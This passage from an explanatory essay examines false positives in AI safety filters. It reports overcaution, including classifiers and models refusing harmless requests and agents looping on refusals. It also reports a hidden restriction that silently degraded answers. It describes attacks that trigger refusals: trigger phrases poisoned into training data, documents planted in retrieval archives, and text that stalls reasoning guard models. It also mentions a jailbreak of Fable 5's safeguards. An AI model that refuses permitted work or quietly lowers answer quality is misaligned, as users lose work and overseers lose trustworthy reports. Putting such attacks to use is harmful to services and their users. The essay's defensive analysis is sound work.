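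In another scenario, the attacker corrupts the main model by adding examples to its training data. With ten added examples, GPT-3.5 refused 57% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 2%. With 20 examples and a trigger phrase in the user's template, GPT-3.5 refused 78% and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

Each of these scenarios requires the attacker to exploit a flaw in the user's software, trick the user into adopting a bad template, control part of an agent system or have access to the training process. Someone who can rewrite files on a victim's computer can usually do more harm than blocking a chatbot. The researchers respond that this attack is harder to notice than a crash. That seems right, because a user who sees a polite refusal is more likely to blame the provider's filter than to look for an intruder. But a user who does suspect something can find and remove the string by inspecting the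 template.

Llama Guard 3 is from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about the guard models of 2026. Some newer guard models reason in writing before they decide, which gives an attacker another way to stop a service. In *From Shield to Target* (2026), text planted in web pages and other data that agents fetch kept such guard models reasoning far longer. The models used 13 to 63 times as many tokens in isolated tests, and delays in complete systems grew up to 148-fold. Text prepared with one open model worked on eight others.

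When this attack makes the guard model time out, the operator has to either let unchecked requests through, which removes the protection, or block them. Blocking them makes every harmless request in the queue a false positive, including those from other agents that share the guard model, even though the model flagged none of them.

### Documents planted to make a model refuse

Many services use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and puts the best few into the prompt. If outsiders can add to the collection, one of them can plant a document that makes the model refuse to answer. In research on this attack, the refusals come from the main model rather than a separate filter, but the user still gets no answer.

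Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, suggest that a business owner might trigger refusals to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary, and that a bad employee might do so to hide customer complaints. A refusal attracts less suspicion than a false answer, because models often decline to answer and a refusal contains no claim to check.

The researchers planted one document per question among the passages the model would retrieve. With the small open models of the time, this blocked answers to 28% to 73% of the questions the system had answered before. Not all of these were safety refusals, since the researchers also counted answers such as "I don't know". Documents made for one model rarely worked on another, with success rates of 0 to 19%.

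The researchers could compare three models with a public safety ranking, and the one with the best overall rating, Llama-2-7B, was the easiest to block. They explain that models earn better ratings partly by being reluctant to answer, and the attack exploits that reluctance. This makes sense, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and the ranking used a modified version of one of them.

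The experiments also produced an accidental false positive without a planted document. A question about where "Sex and the City" takes place set off Gemini 1.5 Pro's filter for sexually explicit content, and the model refused to answer.

Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, used a cruder method, planting text that contained an openly harmful request. It worked well on the models they tested but works much less well on newer ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, repeated the earlier attacks on nine newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and added one of their own. (This is a different team from the one that studied trigger words.) Their new attack uses a document that looks like ordinary reference text, contains no instructions, and presents the subject of the question as too risky or restricted to discuss. The table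 shows the share of questions that each attack blocked in three public question sets.

| Attack | Model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suo and colleagues | GPT-4 | 79.3% | 25.4% | 24.6% |
| Suo and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 4.6% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Shafran and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 25.2% | 21.5% | 19.5% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 94.5% | 76.3% | 68.5% |

The first row comes from a separate study with different samples of questions, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. But the drop in the second row is large enough to suggest that newer models have learned to ignore crude planted requests, though they still act on plausible warnings. In the last row, most of the failed attacks on Natural Questions and MS MARCO failed because the search didn't retrieve the planted document. When it did, GPT-5.2 refused more than 90% of the time.

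The fault lies in trusting a document that any stranger could have uploaded to the model's archive. Caution is otherwise a reasonable response to a document describing a court order against disclosing something, since the model can't check with the court.

The new attack also needs far fewer model calls and is harder to spot. Shafran and colleagues' method needs about 3,900 calls per question by Li and colleagues' count, and most of these go to the victim's own system, where an operator could notice thousands of similar queries. The newer method needs about nine, all to models that the attacker controls. Documents prepared with one model also blocked between 42% and 85% of Natural Questions queries on the others.

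Filters offered limited protection. The older attack produces gibberish, which a perplexity filter detects easily. Its planted documents had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for ordinary ones. The newer attack's documents have normal perplexity. When Meta's Prompt Guard checked the retrieved passages, the blocked share fell from 94.5% to 83.1% on HotpotQA but rose slightly on the other two collections, from 76.3% to 76.9% and from 68.5% to 71.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that the filter removed harmless passages and left the planted one in place, in which case its false positives helped the attacker.

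Rewording the user's question before the search also had mixed results. Shafran and colleagues found that it reduced the success rate of their attack to between 2% and 16%. Without an attack, the system lost answers to 5% to 14% of the questions when they were reworded, though it gained about as many others. Against the newer attack, rewording reduced the blocked share to 43.8% on MS MARCO but made almost no difference on the other two collections.

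An archive can cause such refusals without any attacker. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) mixed harmful passages into the material retrieved for harmless questions, including medical and chemical ones. Models refused some of these questions, depending on the amount of harmful text, its position and the model used. A chemistry department's archive could presumably have the same effect.

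### Older false alarms

People deliberately set off false alarms in computer security systems long before language models existed. An intrusion detector compares network traffic with patterns of known attacks and alerts staff when something matches. In 2001 a program called Stick used the published rules of Snort, an open-source detector, to generate traffic that matched them. The resulting flood of alarms could hide a real attack. Patton, Yurcik and Doss described the same weakness that year in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*.

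A flood of alarms wastes staff time, and a detector that acts on its alarms can also do direct harm. Some systems automatically block any address that seems to be sending attacks, so an attacker can get a customer blocked by forging the customer's address.

Antivirus software has the same weakness. In 2014, Microsoft's scanner warned some Bitcoin users about Stoned, a virus from the 1980s. Somebody had written the virus's signature, but no working virus, into the blockchain, the shared record of transactions that many users keep on their own computers. *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (Wressnegger et al., 2017) worked out signatures from four commercial scanners and showed how an attacker could use them to make a scanner delete a victim's emails.

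These attacks closely resemble the planted refusal string. The attacker knows or works out a pattern and places it in data that someone else must store or read, and an automatic response then does the damage. But an antivirus scanner normally reports which file it flagged, so the user can restore that file or add an exception. A language model's filter often evaluates the combined prompt, and Claude's refusals include a policy category, such as "cyber", but not the passage responsible. This is partly why someone could lose twelve hours to a line on a talk page.

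### Limiting the damage

The reported uses of the test string show that the threat is real, but they were minor. A blogger used it to protect a website, and it stopped an agent from working for a while. Using the string required no skill, but it apparently no longer works. The attacks on guard models are strong but require access that most outsiders don't have. Planted documents look like the most practical threat because an attacker only has to upload them, although Li and colleagues tested them in copies of public datasets, not on a live service. Anyone can also still paste an openly harmful request into a public comment, which should set off any working filter.

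The best protection against this is to check each piece of outside text separately before the software combines it with the user's request. In the hotel example, the filter would remove the rival's review and the model would summarise the rest. This also reduces the harm from ordinary false positives, because a batch of reviews is much more likely to be flagged than any single review. With 50 reviews a night and an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, a service that blocks the whole batch loses the summary on about two nights in five, while one that removes only the flagged reviews loses an average of half a review per night.

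Checking each item separately can miss an attack split across several items, so the service still needs to check the model's answer. Separate checks also don't help when an item passes the filter but makes the main model refuse, as Li and colleagues' documents do.

If a block occurs, the software can look for the cause by retrying with half the items, then with half of the half that fails, and so on. This takes about six rounds when one item in 50 is bad. A provider might mistake the repeated attempts for someone probing its filter, so it may be wiser to run a small guard model on each item instead. Once the software finds the bad item, it has to remove that item from both the saved history and the current prompt, or the next message will fail too.

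If the software silently drops items that set off the filter, people can use the filter to hide a document from the model. A supplier could add a trigger to an unfavourable inspection report, and the model would summarise the file without the report. The software should therefore leave a note in place of the missing item and set the original aside for a person to read.

An unfinished check must also never count as a pass. Olejnik recommends recording it as "assessment incomplete" and repeating it another way, such as with a filter that doesn't use a language model. Developers who use Claude have to program this deliberately, because a refused request comes back marked "succeeded" even in a batch job. Sending the request to a different model may solve the problem if only one provider's filter blocks the text. This is less reliable against planted documents, because a document that works against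 one model often works against others.

Frichette also advises operators to set an alert for sudden rises in refusals. Suppose a service handles 2,000 requests an hour and normally refuses ten of them (0.5%). If refusals vary at random around that average, 25 or more in an hour would almost never happen by chance, so 25 is a reasonable alert threshold. A planted document that blocks a further 2% of requests would add about 40 refusals and trigger the alert within the hour.

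The same alert would miss an attack on a single customer who sends 20 requests a day, because so few refusals would barely change the total. To catch it, the operator has to count refusals separately for each customer, each conversation and each source of outside text. With these counts, Tom's operator would have seen ten refusals in a row in one conversation, all after the same web page entered its history, and would have found the talk page much sooner.

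## How the threshold trades missed attacks against false positives

To see what a higher threshold costs, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, tried three settings on the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

At the highest threshold, the filter stopped flagging nearly two thirds of the harmless prompts it had been flagging, but it also missed more than two fifths of the attacks it had been catching. Meta had reported 71% recall at a 1% false-positive rate in its own tests, so the tradeoff depends heavily on the test data.

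Jacob and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold to meet a target false-positive rate. For a target of 0.1%, an operator could score 10,000 harmless prompts and put the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. The target then holds for traffic that resembles those prompts, but it may not hold for other traffic.

### Reading an ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a filter performs at every threshold. Each threshold gives one point, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. The point is in the bottom left corner if the threshold is so high that the filter flags nothing, and in the top right if the filter flags everything. Flagging texts at random gives a diagonal line between these corners. A good filter's curve rises steeply towards the top left corner before it flattens.

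Changing a filter's threshold trades missed attacks against false positives. To get fewer false positives without missing more attacks, the operator needs a filter that better distinguishes attacks from harmless inputs.

The AUC is the area under this curve, which is 1 for a perfect filter. The area covers the whole range of false-positive rates, including rates of 30% or 80% that no service would accept. Jacob and colleagues show how misleading this can be:

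| Guard model | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield, using FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| PromptShield, using FLAN-T5-large | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| PromptShield, using Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

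Prompt Guard has a much higher AUC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Even the model with a nearly perfect AUC misses a third of the attacks at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

PromptShield leads partly because its developers trained it on one part of their own benchmark and tested it on another. They also set the thresholds on the test data, which they say they should not have done. The last column is the least certain because a false positive rate of 0.05% on a test of about 24,000 prompts means a dozen false positives at most.

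### What F1 and accuracy leave out

F1, the measure that combines precision and recall, can be written as

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false positives)

A missed attack and a false positive lower a filter's F1 score about equally. Suppose two filters each judge 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. One catches every harmful request but also flags 22 harmless ones. The other catches 82 harmful requests and flags no harmless ones. Both have an F1 of 0.90, even though their false positive rates are 22% and 0%.

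F1 also changes with the mix of requests. A filter with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate scores 0.92 if half the test set is harmful and 0.70 if only 7% is, which is roughly the share in ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks guard models by their average F1 on ToxicChat and two other sets. It also reports recall and the share of safe content that each model allows, because F1 doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. (NVIDIA was a partner in the comparison, which includes several of its own models.)

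Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is an even worse measure when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate is 99% accurate. Switching it off would raise accuracy to 99.99%.

### When attacks are rare

Let b be the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Then

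precision = b·r ÷ (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

Of 1,000,000 requests, suppose 100 are harmful and the filter catches 99 of them. The table shows how precision depends on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | about 50% |

Perfect recall would add a single true flag to each row. Nearly all the room for improvement is in the false-positive rate.

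Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through a medical test example and then applied the same reasoning to computer security. His imaginary network produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion still needs a false-positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected that people would stop responding to alarms if there were 100 false ones a day and two real ones.

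An honest user's chance of being blocked doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, but the rarer they are, the more harmless requests the filter blocks for each attack it stops. In the first row of the table, that ratio is about 101 to 1.

An ROC curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged. Both shares stay the same whether attacks make up half the traffic or a ten-thousandth of it, so the curve can't show what fraction of flagged prompts are attacks. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, therefore recommend plotting that fraction, called precision, against recall, the share of attacks caught, when one group is much larger than the other.

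The strongest detector in *PIDS-Bench* has an F1 of 0.988 on a test set that is about half attacks. The same detector's precision would be 89% if one in 10 inputs were an attack, 43% at one in 100, and 7% at one in 1,000. At one in 1,000, its F1 would be only about 0.13.

### Many checks in one run

A filter may check an agent hundreds of times in one run as the agent calls tools and reads the results. If a single flag stops the run, each check adds to the chance of stopping a harmless one, as happens when a long document is checked in pieces. Over 200 independent checks, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per check stops 18% of harmless runs, and a rate of 1% stops 87%.

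Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both error rates for a classifier used in a real product. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode the classifier decides whether to allow risky actions that a person would otherwise have to approve. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff, a fast first stage blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions. A second stage, which reasons about everything the first one flags, reduced this to 0.4%. However, the two stages together missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.

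At a false positive rate of 0.4% per check, more than half of harmless runs with 200 independent checks would contain at least one false block. Anthropic lets these runs continue by returning the block to the agent with a reason, so the agent can try something else. A run stops only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If errors were independent, about one 200-check run in 80,000 would have three false blocks in a row.

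Errors within a run are rarely independent, because the agent keeps working on the same subject and a second attempt often resembles the first. If each retry had a 50% chance of another false block, nearly one run in five would end after three false blocks in a row. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) describes a loop in models trained to resist injections. The model refuses a harmless step, the software retries, and the same words cause another refusal. In earlier experiments it cites, the share of tasks that timed out rose from 13% to as much as 99%.

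If one flag stops a run, correlation between flags reduces the number of runs lost but concentrates the losses. Suppose a company's filter flags 10% of checks in the tenth of agent runs that its network security team starts, and none in the rest. The filter still flags 1% of all checks on average. It now stops 10% of runs instead of 87%, but the security team loses practically every run.

A false-positive rate per check is a poor guide to how many runs will finish. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) instead counts a harmless task as a false positive if the agent refuses needlessly at any point. One defence, MAGE, caused such refusals in 5 of 50 tasks, and all 5 involved databases or the command line. The two other defences caused none, but with only 50 tasks, their true rates could still be as high as about 6%.

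False positives can directly reduce the number of safe tasks an agent completes. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. Without a filter, an agent completed 61.9% of its safe tasks. With a guard model that had a 26.8% false-positive rate, it completed 45.2%, almost exactly what would be expected if the guard model blocked 26.8% of the safe tasks at random.

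### PIDS-Bench and the limits of the threshold

A higher threshold helps harmless text only if that text scores lower than most attacks. *PIDS-Bench* tested this on its hard benign prompts.

The study uses seven detectors, three of the researchers' own and four ready-made. Of the 1,472 hard benign prompts, 872 come from three public collections of requests and conversations. The researchers selected these by topic, such as security or system prompts, without looking at any detector's output. They wrote the other 600 themselves to get a higher share of difficult cases. A second person relabelled a sample of 200 without seeing the original labels, and agreed with them about whether the prompt was harmless in all but one case.

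The researchers trained each of their own three detectors five times from different random starting points and tried thresholds from 0 to 1. They looked for a threshold that gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test set, which requires catching at least 90% of the attacks, and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the outside prompts. They found none for any detector in any run. The first three columns of figures in the table are for a threshold of 0.5.

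| Detector | F1, ordinary test | False positives, ordinary test | False positives, outside prompts | Lowest rate on outside prompts with F1 of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 24.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 27.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3-FT | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 22.6% |

The figures for the two neural networks are averages over the five runs. The best single run, one of DistilBERT's, got down to 12.3%.

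This search did not include the ready-made detectors. The researchers tested ProtectAI v2 and DeBERTa-PI at only one alternative threshold each, the one with the best F1 on separate validation data. At these thresholds, ProtectAI v2 reached an F1 of 0.93 and flagged 32% of all the hard benign prompts, while DeBERTa-PI reached an F1 of 0.81 and flagged 69%.

The threshold has so little effect because few scores fall in the middle of the range. In one run of DeBERTa-v3-FT, 63% of the hard benign prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more, so moving the threshold between those values changes the verdict on at most about one in 20 of these prompts. The threshold with the best validation F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five runs, yet the detector's error rates barely differed.

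The researchers chose the F1 requirement, however, and an operator who can tolerate more missed attacks can reduce false positives further. With a threshold picked specifically for these prompts, DistilBERT could reduce its false-positive rate on the whole hard benign set to 5%, but it would then catch only 79% of the ordinary attacks.

Correcting poor calibration, one possible cause of the false positives, did not change the two neural networks' false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 really are attacks. Both networks were overconfident, so the researchers shrank the raw scores towards the middle of the scale, which halved the calibration error.

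That result was certain in advance, because the correction never moves a score across 0.5. More generally, any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order has the same effect as some change of threshold, and the researchers had already tried the different thresholds. The problem is that the detectors rank many harmless prompts above some real attacks.

The researchers therefore suspect that the features the detectors learned cause the false positives. Results from the word-frequency detector support this. Its group of heavily weighted words that includes "disregard" appears in 23% of the outside prompts, and it gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks. A simple list of patterns used for comparison caught only 3.5% of the ordinary attacks but flagged 23% of the hard benign prompts, so vocabulary alone can cause many of these errors. The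 explanation remains a hypothesis for the neural networks.

They also tried retraining the two networks with 419 additional harmless prompts full of security language. The table shows false-positive rates before and after.

| Detector | Researchers' own prompts | Outside prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-FT | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

Retraining nearly eliminated the false positives on prompts that resembled the new examples. On the outside prompts, it had no measurable effect on DeBERTa-v3-FT, and DistilBERT's improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Using 100, 200 or 300 examples instead of 419 made no consistent difference. I think the networks learned to recognise the style of the new examples, which would be another shortcut. Examples taken from public conversations might work better, but the researchers did not test any.

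The researchers call this pattern "provenance-sensitive over-defense", because the false positive rate depends on where the harmless prompts come from. Even among the outside prompts, DeBERTa-v3-FT flagged 37% from LMSYS (a collection of real chatbot conversations), 18% from OpenAssistant and 5% from Dolly. Of the three, only LMSYS had supplied no harmless training examples. The difference between sources remained after the researchers accounted for how many prompts were phrased as instructions.

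How often a detector would block ordinary users depends on how common security talk is on the service, so none of these percentages estimates that rate. DeBERTa-v3-FT flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the ordinary test and 31.4% of the outside prompts. If prompts like the outside ones made up 1% of harmless traffic, it would flag about 1.5% of harmless prompts overall. On a help desk for programmers where they made up 20%, it would flag about 7%.

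### When a high false-positive rate is rational

Whether a false-positive rate is too high depends on what each error costs. Let M be the cost of missing a harmful request and F the cost of a false positive. With b, r and f as before,

expected cost per request = b(1 − r)M + (1 − b)fF

In an invented example, an operator receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and must choose between two thresholds. The strict threshold catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, while the lenient threshold catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.1%. Each false positive wastes two dollars' worth of the user's time.

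| Setting | Missed | False positives | Total cost if a miss costs $500 | Total cost if a miss costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 9,999 | about $20,500 | about $1.02 million |
| Lenient | 10 | about 1,000 | about $7,000 | about $10 million |

The strict setting prevents nine more misses but causes about 9,000 more false positives, so it is the better choice if a miss does more than about 1,000 times as much harm as a false positive. A filter for rude jokes should be lenient, but for a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, the strict setting can be right even though 99 of every 100 flags are wrong. This is the reason for a deliberate safety margin. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

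M should be the expected harm from a missed attack after accounting for all other protections. Many missed injections fail anyway, and the main model may refuse a harmful request that the filter let through. F, the harm from a false positive, varies too. Falling back to a weaker model does most people little harm, but a block in the middle of an urgent task can do a lot.

Artificial Analysis advises favouring whichever error is less harmful for the product, and recommends strict filters for clinical tools and child safety. I think clinical tools are a doubtful example, because a strict filter might block a doctor's question about an overdose while a patient is waiting for treatment.

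The advice also assumes that the operator is the one harmed by errors, but most of F falls on users who had no say in the threshold. Mike Loukides, who compiles a monthly survey of technology trends for O'Reilly, had used Claude every day for a couple of months to collect technology news when Sonnet 5's safeguards flagged the task. When he asked why, Claude blamed a description of one news site that mentioned vulnerabilities and exploits. After he reworded the description, Claude still refused every request in the old session, including one to save the corrected file, but a new session worked.

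Loukides accepts that no filter can avoid both missed attacks and false positives. He complains that users can't find out in advance what the rules allow, and that the rules can change overnight and break something that worked.

The people harmed by a missed attack never agreed to the threshold either, and many have never used the service, so lack of consent can't settle where the threshold belongs. But it is a reason to distrust the operator's own estimate of F. A company notices when customers cancel, but its accounts don't show the hour a paying customer spends rewording a harmless request.

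## False positives in deployed systems in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that it knew would block many harmless requests. Over the next three months, it made a hidden restriction visible, added a classifier that caused more false positives, and then made two updates to reduce them. Anthropic explained these changes publicly, so outsiders can see how a large safety margin works in a product that anyone can buy, though all the figures come from the company itself.

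### The June launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different filters. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Fable's classifiers screen for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. At launch, when a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice.

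These filters covered far more than openly dangerous requests. Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable fell back on "most requests related to biology and chemistry", according to Anthropic's launch post. One reason was a test in which Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task. Such predictions are useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

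Anthropic had decided to block nearly all biology questions, which largely explains the fallback on "What is protein?". Anthropic conceded in its launch post that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". That figure includes correct blocks and covers all sessions, most of which presumably have nothing to do with biology or hacking, so it is not a false-positive rate. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the filter stopped all of them, the overall rate would be only 3%, but a biology teacher would get a fallback every time. Anthropic also published the figure on launch day and called it early data, so it can't reflect the general public's later use of the model.

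Tests of the main model alone don't detect classifier false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which succeeded Fable 5 in September, reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects through the API and 0.59% in the Claude app. Anthropic ran this test without the production classifiers, so these rates leave out harmless requests that the classifiers would have blocked.

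How much a fallback disrupts the user's work depends on whether the work can continue. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and gave it zero for any task in which a safeguard intervened. Fable 5 scored 17.1%, against 26.9% for Claude Opus 5, a newer model with narrower filters. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks the safeguards interrupted, so it is unknown how much of the gap they caused.

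The loss from a false positive in a chat can be small. By August, biology questions for Fable were going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 outscored Fable 5 on a test of general knowledge work, 1,824 points to 1,723. Someone who asked about a blood test and got an answer from Opus 5 may have lost only some confidence in the product.

### The invisible safeguard

Fable launched with one more restriction, which Understanding AI found on page 13 of the model's system card. Anthropic planned to lower the quality of answers to prompts that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, and the change would "not be visible to the user". *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter item on the release, also lists these degraded answers separately from the topics that Fable wouldn't answer. The 5% figure counts fallbacks, so it presumably excludes these degraded answers.

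Critics objected immediately. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". Others worried that a hidden filter would distort the results of academics who measure what models can do.

Secrecy also makes a false positive much harder to correct. Suppose a student asks why the small language model she is training has stopped improving, and the filter mistakes her for a competitor. If the fallback is visible, she knows what happened and can rephrase the question or use another service, but if it is hidden, she gets a poor answer and may conclude that the question is hard or that Fable is bad at machine learning. She then has no reason to complain, so the company also loses evidence about its errors.

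Anthropic reversed course the day after the launch. Flagged requests of this kind would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users...* A spokesperson apologised and said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which it said did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work.

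One argument for hiding a filter's decisions is that someone who sees every block can change the request and try again. Anthropic's robustness test gives an automated attacker this kind of feedback over as many as 400 calls to the model. If visible blocks make a filter easier to probe, a company may need a wider safety margin to get the same protection, which would mean more false positives for honest users.

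But hiding the decision is more likely to fool the student who asked for an explanation than a competitor who wants faster training code. The competitor can run the code and see that it is slow, while the student has no similar way to test the explanation.

### How the safety margin works

*Redeploying Fable 5*, published by Anthropic on 30 June 2026, explains the company's reasoning with diagrams that arrange requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones, such as looking for security vulnerabilities, in between. A classifier with no safety margin would start blocking at the first ambiguous request. Anthropic adds a margin by making the classifier start earlier, so it also blocks requests that are probably benign. The margin shown for Fable is much wider than the one for earlier models.

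The classifier needs a margin because it can only estimate a request's risk. In an invented example, requests have a true risk between 0 and 100, the company wants to block everything from 60 upwards, and the classifier's estimate can be up to 15 points too high or too low. A request with a true risk of 60 might score 45, so the classifier has to block every score of 45 or more. A harmless request with a true risk of 30 might also score 45. The classifier will therefore block some requests with a true risk between 30 and 60 that the company wants to allow.

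Now suppose a better classifier is never wrong by more than 5 points. The company can move the boundary to 55 and still catch everything it wants to, and only harmless requests with a true risk of 50 or more could be caught by mistake. In general, the range of harmless requests that could be caught is twice as wide as the classifier's largest error. A company can therefore promise to narrow the margin later without giving up protection, provided the classifier improves.

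The margin is also meant to limit what jailbreaks can reach. Many jailbreaks are narrow, and Anthropic's diagram shows a minor one that gets past the classifier but reaches only requests inside the margin. The attacker then gets only something the company already considered very likely harmless. More serious jailbreaks reach one harmful behaviour or, in the worst case, a whole class of them.

The diagrams probably make the false positives look more orderly than they are. They place every wrongly blocked request next to the boundary, which implies that the classifier always ranks requests roughly correctly. But in *PIDS-Bench*, detectors gave near-certain scores to harmless texts that merely contained security vocabulary. If Fable's classifiers sometimes make the same kind of mistake, some wrongly blocked requests are far from the boundary. The margin wasn't deliberately set to block those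 requests, and narrowing it slightly wouldn't release them.

Anthropic's inconsistent use of the term "false positive" obscures the difference between deliberate and mistaken blocks. In June and August, the company counted blocks inside the margin as false positives. The September system card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes those blocks because they are deliberate. By that definition, many of the blocks that annoyed biology students in June were not false positives.

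### The July classifier

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

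Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored Fable on 1 July. It acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks", but gave no figure for the increase.

This is hard to reconcile with the argument for the margin. If a jailbreak that reaches only the margin does little harm, there is little to gain by blocking it at the expense of people debugging their code. The calculation in the previous section suggests why Anthropic did so anyway. A missed request can do far more damage to a company than it does to anyone else. This one had helped to take Anthropic's best public model off the market for more than two weeks, and the new classifier was part of how the company resolved the matter with the government. Anthropic could have seen a large number of interrupted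 debugging sessions as a smaller problem, though the people in those sessions might have disagreed.

### The August biology update

On 7 August, Anthropic reported that it had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail and asking experts for comments. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier.

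The accompanying diagram shows only that the boundary has moved towards the harmful end, which could result from changing the threshold alone. Retraining can also change the order in which the classifier ranks requests.

Fable could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and help students learn biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, because helpful and harmful uses are hard to tell apart in these fields. Anthropic's example is captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked all work on the venom would have blocked this research too.

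The 85% describes fallbacks, which include correct ones. The table shows two invented ways to arrive at it.

| Requests that fall back | At launch | After: all dual-use requests still caught | After: some dual-use requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 900 | 50 | 80 |
| Dual-use or harmful | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

The total falls by 85% in both cases. In the first, false positives fall by 94% and the filter still catches everything it used to catch. In the second, they fall by 91%, but the filter misses 30 requests that it used to catch. So if the classifier still stops most of what it should, false positives probably fell by more than 85%. The fallback figure doesn't show whether misses increased. Anthropic wrote that it had verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it did not report the classifier's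 recall.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the improvement differently, stating that the biology safeguards fire 85% less often for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure covered all biology fallbacks, and research requests still fall back, so both statements can be true only if elementary questions made up nearly all the fallbacks at launch. That is possible, since many more people ask about a sore throat than about protein design, but the company may also have loosely reworded a single measurement.

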